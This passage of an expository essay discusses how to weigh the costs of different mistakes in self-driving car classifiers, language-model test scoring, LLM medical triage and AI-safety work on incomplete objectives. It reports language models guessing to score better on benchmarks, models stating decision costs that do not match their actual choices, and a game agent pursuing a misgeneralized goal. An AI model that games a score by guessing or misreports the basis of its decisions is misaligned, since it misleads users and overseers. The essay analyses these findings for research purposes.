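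Designers may have a reason to set a low penalty for crashes. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that the right penalty would then depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest first deciding how much risk would be acceptable on a real road, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it to the proper level as the car improves.

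Designers usually tune reward functions by trial and error instead. Knox and colleagues heard from the researchers behind eight of the publications, and all eight had adjusted their reward functions this way until the car drove satisfactorily. The final numbers reflect what worked for one learning algorithm in one simulator. They don't measure how bad a crash is, just as Philadelphia's final ratio didn't measure the harm of a serious crime.

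Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money as a better starting point. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose one in 10,000 missed stop signs leads to a death. A missed sign then costs an average of $1,160 in deaths alone. If a false stop wastes ten cents' worth of people's time, the ratio is 11,600, but if it costs a dollar because the driver behind sometimes runs into the car, the ratio is 1,160. The method replaces one hard question with several smaller ones, some of which have official answers, but the result can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

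### Language models that guess

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can also make two kinds of mistake. It can give a wrong answer, or it can abstain by replying "I don't know" when its best guess would have been right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models count a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

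A language model gives wrong answers partly because it lacks knowledge. In the first stage of training, it learns from a very large collection of text, which contains little information about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. But the later stages of training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know a date.

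The usual scoring discourages models from saying "I don't know". A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. Another gives the same 70 answers, guesses the other 30 and gets 6 of them right. The second model scores 76 and the first scores 70, although the second made 24 false statements and the first made none.

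Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If the penalty is *c* and the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above *t* should therefore set the penalty at

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The formula is another version of the car's decision threshold. The car's threshold is low because failing to act is the worse mistake, while the model's is high because answering is worse.

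| Required confidence *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a confidence of about 67%. In the example with 100 questions, a penalty of 1 is enough to reverse the result, because the guessing model drops to 52 points while the other stays at 70.

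In 2025, Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten widely used tests were scored. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Penalties for wrong answers were common only in specialised tests of how often models make things up. They doubt that adding more of these specialised tests would help much while the best-known tests still reward guessing.

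Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for much longer. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. The penalty can be small. If a right answer earns four marks and a wrong one loses one, answering raises the expected score whenever the test-taker is more than 20% confident. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so it still raises the expected score slightly. A penalty this small discourages only the worst guesses, and it would do little to stop a language model from inventing birthdays.

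Choosing the size of the penalty raises the same problem as choosing a cost ratio. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the real-world harm of a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would instead state the required confidence in the instructions for each question. The number could then be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, because the test would measure whether the model adjusts to the stated number. If the penalty is left unstated, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on the penalty the designer chose.

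This is close to Jeffrey's proposal for scientists, since the model has to work with any ratio and someone else supplies the right one when it matters. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether the new scoring would make models invent fewer answers, so the case for it depends on the arithmetic of guessing. They also acknowledge that the scoring treats all wrong answers to a question alike, however large the error. A test designer could require more confidence for questions about medicine than for ones about birthdays, but would then have to decide how much worse a wrong dose is than no answer.

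## Whether the gap is a specification problem or a modelling problem

More training data could teach a language model more correct doses, but a test designer would still need to know how much worse a wrong dose is than no answer. A carmaker would likewise need to know how much worse one mistake about a stop sign is than another. If the missing cost ratio is a specification problem, someone has to supply it however good the classifier becomes, whereas better cameras and more images might make it unnecessary if it is a modelling problem.

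### Why correct labels don't determine the costs

The argument that the gap is a specification problem has four steps.

1. From images with correct labels, a classifier can learn the probability of each class. With enough of them, it can learn that 2% of the objects that look like the one behind the hedge are stop signs.
2. A label records what the object was. It contains no information about how bad it would be to get that object wrong.
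3. Someone with a cost ratio *r* of 10 wants the car to drive past the object behind the hedge, and someone with a ratio of 1,000 wants it to stop. They can use the same images and agree about every label.
4. Another million labelled images would make the 2% more precise, but would give neither person a reason to change their ratio.

Careless or cautious annotators can introduce a ratio between the harms of two kinds of mistake through their labels. If they mark every doubtful object as a stop sign, the car will stop more often. But some of those labels will be wrong, and the annotators will have chosen the ratio without stating it.

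Medical researchers have the same gap in their data. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual sequence or take it out of that sequence. The researchers compared seven ratios, fixed in advance, for weighing the two possible mistakes against each other. The ratios run from 0.1 to 9, which gives thresholds from 91% down to 10%. More kidney records could improve the predictions, but they wouldn't show which ratio is right.

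*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to tell the two kinds of problem apart. A system with the wrong objective does harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, whereas a system with the right objective would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. By this test, a wrong cost ratio is a specification problem. Suppose a network learns from an infinite number of street photographs but treats both mistakes as equally bad. If the view of the hedge leaves a 2% chance of a stop sign, the car will drive on, and anyone who thinks missing a sign is more than 49 times as bad as stopping needlessly will object.

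Amodei and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the designer can judge what the system should do, but each judgement takes too much work to make often. A transport official might be able to decide what the car should do at one junction after an afternoon with the crash records, but she can't do that for every junction in the country.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) treat identifying picture tiles that contain a traffic light as a task that is fairly easy to specify. This is true of the labels, and in a website's picture puzzle, missing a traffic light matters about as much as selecting a tile without one. These mistakes aren't equally serious in a car, so a precise definition of a traffic light still leaves the objective incomplete.

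Rudner and Toner distinguish between what designers want (the ideal specification), the objective they give the system (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). If a carmaker wants a cost ratio of 1,000 but trains with equal costs, the ideal and design specifications differ, which is a specification problem. If it trains with a ratio of 1,000 and the car still misses signs in plain view, the problem is probably in the modelling.

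### What better prediction can do

The argument that the gap is a modelling problem starts with a classifier that is always certain and always right. It would never miss a stop sign or stop for a postbox, so its decisions would be the same however we weighted those two mistakes, and nobody would have to choose a ratio.

An imperfect classifier can be accurate enough that most disputes over how much worse one mistake is than another don't affect its decisions. Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects that each have a 2% chance of being a stop sign. If we treat missing a stop sign as 10 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car drives past all of them, and if we treat it as 1,000 times as bad, the car stops for all of them. With a better camera, the classifier gives 20 of the objects a 99.5% chance and the other 980 a 0.01% chance. The car then stops for the 20 and drives past the 980 under either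 ratio.

However, if the ratio is wrong, better prediction can make the results worse before it makes them better. Suppose a missed stop sign is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, but the car treats them as equally bad and stops only when the chance of a stop sign is at least 50%. It stops for a group of objects that each have a 60% chance of being a stop sign, and the average harm is 0.4 false stops per object. A better camera splits the group into two halves, one with a 90% chance and one with a 30% chance. The car now drives past the second half, where the expected harm is equal to 300 false stops per object, and the average for the whole group rises to about 150. With a ratio of 1,000, the car would have kept stopping for both halves. Engineers therefore can't count on a better classifier to make up for a bad ratio until the classifier is nearly certain about everything.

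Some uncertainty will remain in any case. No camera can detect a stop sign hidden behind a hedge. A map of known stop signs would help, but it won't include one that a road crew put up this morning.

### Probabilities of one in a thousand

High ratios also require very accurate probabilities. With a ratio of 999, the car should drive past an object only if the chance of a stop sign is below a threshold of 0.1%. To check the classifier's probabilities near this threshold, an engineer could collect objects that it puts just below 0.1% and look for stop signs among them. If 0.1% of such objects were stop signs, the chance of finding none among *n* of them would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. She therefore needs about 3,000 objects with no stop signs among them to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

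*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) gives a general formula for this kind of check and applies it to people reviewing a system's behaviour in a simulator. To show that the failure rate is at most *δ*, with at most a *ν* chance of being wrong, it is enough to find no failures in ln(1/*ν*)/*δ* cases.

| Cost ratio *r* | Threshold | Cases needed, with no stop sign among them |
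|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 30 |
| 99 | 1% | 300 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

These are minimum numbers. If the true rate is 0.05%, well below the limit, 3,000 objects will still include at least one stop sign about 78% of the time. If they include exactly one, the engineer needs about 4,700 objects to reach the same confidence. The objects also have to be independent, so 3,000 video frames of the same hedge don't count as 3,000 objects. And a low average can hide a dangerously high rate in a small part of the sample, for example if nearly all the objects are in daylight and the classifier fails at night.

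Without accurate probabilities, even the right cost ratio may not improve decisions. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from screening for osteoarthritis, where a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm and the threshold is therefore one third. Patients in one group have a 40% chance of the disease, so they should be classified as positive. With accurate probabilities, using this threshold instead of 50% reduces the expected cost across all patients by 17.4%. But an overconfident model that triples the log-odds puts the group's chance at 22.9%, which is below both thresholds, so switching between them makes no difference. The same distortion would turn a 2% chance of a stop sign into less than one in 100,000.

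The choice of ratio therefore affects how hard the modelling problem is. If officials raise the ratio from 1,000 to 10,000, the engineers need about ten times as many test cases to show that the car meets the new standard.

### Costs of labels and costs of outcomes

A cost matrix assigns a cost to each wrong label, but a wrong label does no harm by itself. The harm comes from what follows, such as a crash at 50 kilometres per hour. The cost of a missed stop sign is therefore an average over its possible consequences:

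*M* = sum of (probability of each consequence × cost of that consequence).

The cost of a false stop, *F*, works the same way. Engineers can estimate the probabilities from crash records, traffic counts and simulations, so this part of the ratio is a modelling problem.

It can be a large part, because the transport official's ratio rises and falls with the share of missed signs that lead to a crash, even if her view of crashes stays the same. A car that measured its speed and detected approaching traffic could estimate *M* separately at each junction.

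To see what remains, suppose engineers could predict the consequences perfectly and everyone accepted the following invented figures.

| | A million missed stop signs | A million false stops |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 0 |
| Serious injuries | 1,000 | 2 |
| Hours of delay | 0 | 1,400 |

The official thinks a death is as bad as 100,000 hours of delay and a serious injury as bad as 1,000 hours. For her, the missed signs are as bad as 11 million hours of delay and the false stops as bad as 3,400, a ratio of about 3,200. Her colleague puts a death at 1,000,000 hours and a serious injury at 100,000. For him, the missed signs are as bad as 200 million hours and the false stops as bad as 201,400, a ratio of about 990.

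He gives much more weight to injuries than she does, but his ratio is lower because the two injuries from false stops matter far more to him than the delay. An engineer who heard only that he "cares more about safety" would have changed the ratio in the wrong direction.

They already agree about everything that will happen, so no further prediction about traffic can show which of them is right. But better modelling has made their question easier, because they no longer have to imagine an average junction and can use the same weights for deaths, injuries and delays everywhere. Governments already publish values for some of these, including the figure for preventing a death that Knox and colleagues used.

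### Telling the two apart in medical triage

ChatGPT Health is a consumer service that, among other things, advises people whether to go to an emergency department. In a test with written cases, it recognised only 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it missed emergencies because its medical judgement was poor or because it assigned too low a cost to missing them.

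The researchers gave the same cases to several language models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query and for a recommendation in a separate query. All the models were good at ranking the patients. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time.

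Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. When they said it was 5 or 10 times worse, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly half, and needless referrals did not increase. They conclude that an unstated preference against sending too many people to hospital explains much of the original failure.

The evidence suggests that the earlier decisions were inconsistent as well as based on a wrong ratio. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms, so it alone probably doesn't explain an improvement without extra false alarms. Yamin and colleagues found that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, and they suggest that it may not have followed any single ratio. They couldn't test the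 version of the service that had failed, because it was no longer available.

Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose its ratio, have clinicians review a modest number of local cases, and find the threshold that gives the lowest total cost for those cases. This can correct for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The hospital still has to choose the ratio, and they see no universally correct one, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different thresholds.

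### Language models as a source of cost judgements

People's views about deaths and delays are facts about people, and language models learn from a large amount of human writing. If a model could predict those views, engineers might get the ratio by modelling after all.

Some results look promising. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, rated 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. The paper still disputes that such models simulate human psychology, and it presents counterexamples to a broader claim about a model called Centaur.

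A high correlation is also weak evidence that a model's cost ratios match people's. Suppose people assign costs of 1, 50 and 100 to three mistakes and a model assigns 51, 100 and 150. The correlation is perfect, but the worst mistake is 100 times as costly as the mildest in people's ratings and only about three times as costly in the model's.

Agreement with the average person can also hide how much people disagree. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people around the world chose what a self-driving car should do in a crash where someone had to die. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models mostly favour the same options as people do overall, but choose them almost every time, even where people are more divided. An engineer who relied on such a model could easily conclude that people agree when they don't. How well the models' answers match people's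 also depends on the language of the prompt.

More capable models may not close the gap. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of American adults on several kinds of moral concern. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to concerns that liberals tend to stress, and less to concerns that conservatives tend to stress. Models from different companies differed systematically, and at every major company the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. The study used one human sample and a limited set of questions, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

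A language model that makes recommendations also applies some ratio. In the triage study, the ratios that the models seemed to use when nobody stated one varied widely and changed with the amount of reasoning the researchers allowed. A hospital that doesn't state a ratio is therefore choosing one when it chooses a product.

Asking the model for its ratio doesn't reliably reveal it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models diagnose patients or defer the decision. They asked each model what costs it was using, and also inferred the costs that best explained its choices. The stated costs matched 24% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, while the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions, but the stated costs were still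 a poor guide to what the models did.

The alternative is to tell the model which ratio to use. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older models and the records of 768 patients, some with diabetes. A model should call more patients high-risk as missed cases become more costly, and fewer as false alarms do. Each model was tested with three wordings of the ratio, and only 2 of the 12 combinations passed. These were the two larger models, and only with the original wording. Newer models did better in the triage study, where GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, while two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough.

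A model could also detect when the ratio of costs is missing. One case in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) involves a student who has passed none of his courses and may drop out. If needless support costs 100 and failing to help costs 1,000, the model should recommend support when the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%. Some versions replace one of the costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the support takes. The model should then report a probability, name the missing cost and make no recommendation.

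When asked for a direct answer, six small models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on such examples, they did so in 85% to 99.7%. The untrained models also changed their probabilities when the researchers mentioned costs, typically by around 20 percentage points more than chance variation would explain. With a threshold of 0.1%, a shift that large would make the probability useless. Training reduced this error too, but even a well-trained model can only detect that the ratio is missing.

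Even if a future model could predict everyone's answers perfectly, the carmaker would still need a rule for combining the passenger's 50, the pedestrian's 500 and the following driver's 20. The model might also predict that the official's answer would change with the kind of question, but that wouldn't show which kind to ask. An engineer could have the model predict which rule most people would accept, but would first have to decide which people to count.

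### Other ways for an objective to go wrong

Researchers in AI safety have studied objectives that leave something out. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers rewarded it only for cleaning, so the objective contains no penalty for breaking a vase. Similarly, a carmaker that trains a model with equal costs for all errors has treated a crash as no worse than a short delay, probably without meaning to.

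*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, shows mathematically when such omissions become disastrous. In one example, a website's value is the sum of its scores for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. The numbers below show one possible outcome if no score can fall below zero.

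| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first, then becomes worse than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually does unlimited harm if raising one score indefinitely means giving up ever more of the others, and a neglected score can fall far enough. They suggest limiting the system's effect on whatever the objective leaves out, or letting people revise the objective while the system is running.

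A system can also fail when its objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that receive correct feedback in training but learn to pursue a different goal, which shows only in new situations. In one game, a program earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned nothing. The program trained on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In rounds of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and picked up fewer apples than it could have. Training on rounds of 100 steps fixed the problem.

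The car's classifier could fail in a similar way. If every stop sign in the training images stands beside a painted line, the classifier may learn to rely on the line and miss a temporary sign at roadworks, even if its engineers used the right ratio. More varied images would fix that, just as longer rounds fixed the game, but they wouldn't correct a wrong ratio.

The two-class classifier differs from the website because its objective counts both possible mistakes and gets only their relative weight wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omissions therefore doesn't apply to it. A perfect classifier would make neither mistake, so the wrong weight would do no harm, whereas a perfect optimiser would do the website the most damage. A cleaning robot can break things that its designers never thought of, but a carmaker that has to tell stop signs from postboxes already knows both possible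 mistakes and lacks only their relative weight.

A classifier also can't influence which images it will see next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that learning from a fixed set of examples is "non-strategic", meaning that the system doesn't change the world in order to score better. They conclude that most machine learning in use is safe from the alignment problem as they define it. But in their proof, the check for harm depends only on the image and its correct label, not on the classifier's answer, so a classifier that missed every stop sign would pass. The theorem rules out manipulation of the surroundings, but it doesn't address whether a missed stop sign counts as 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a false stop.
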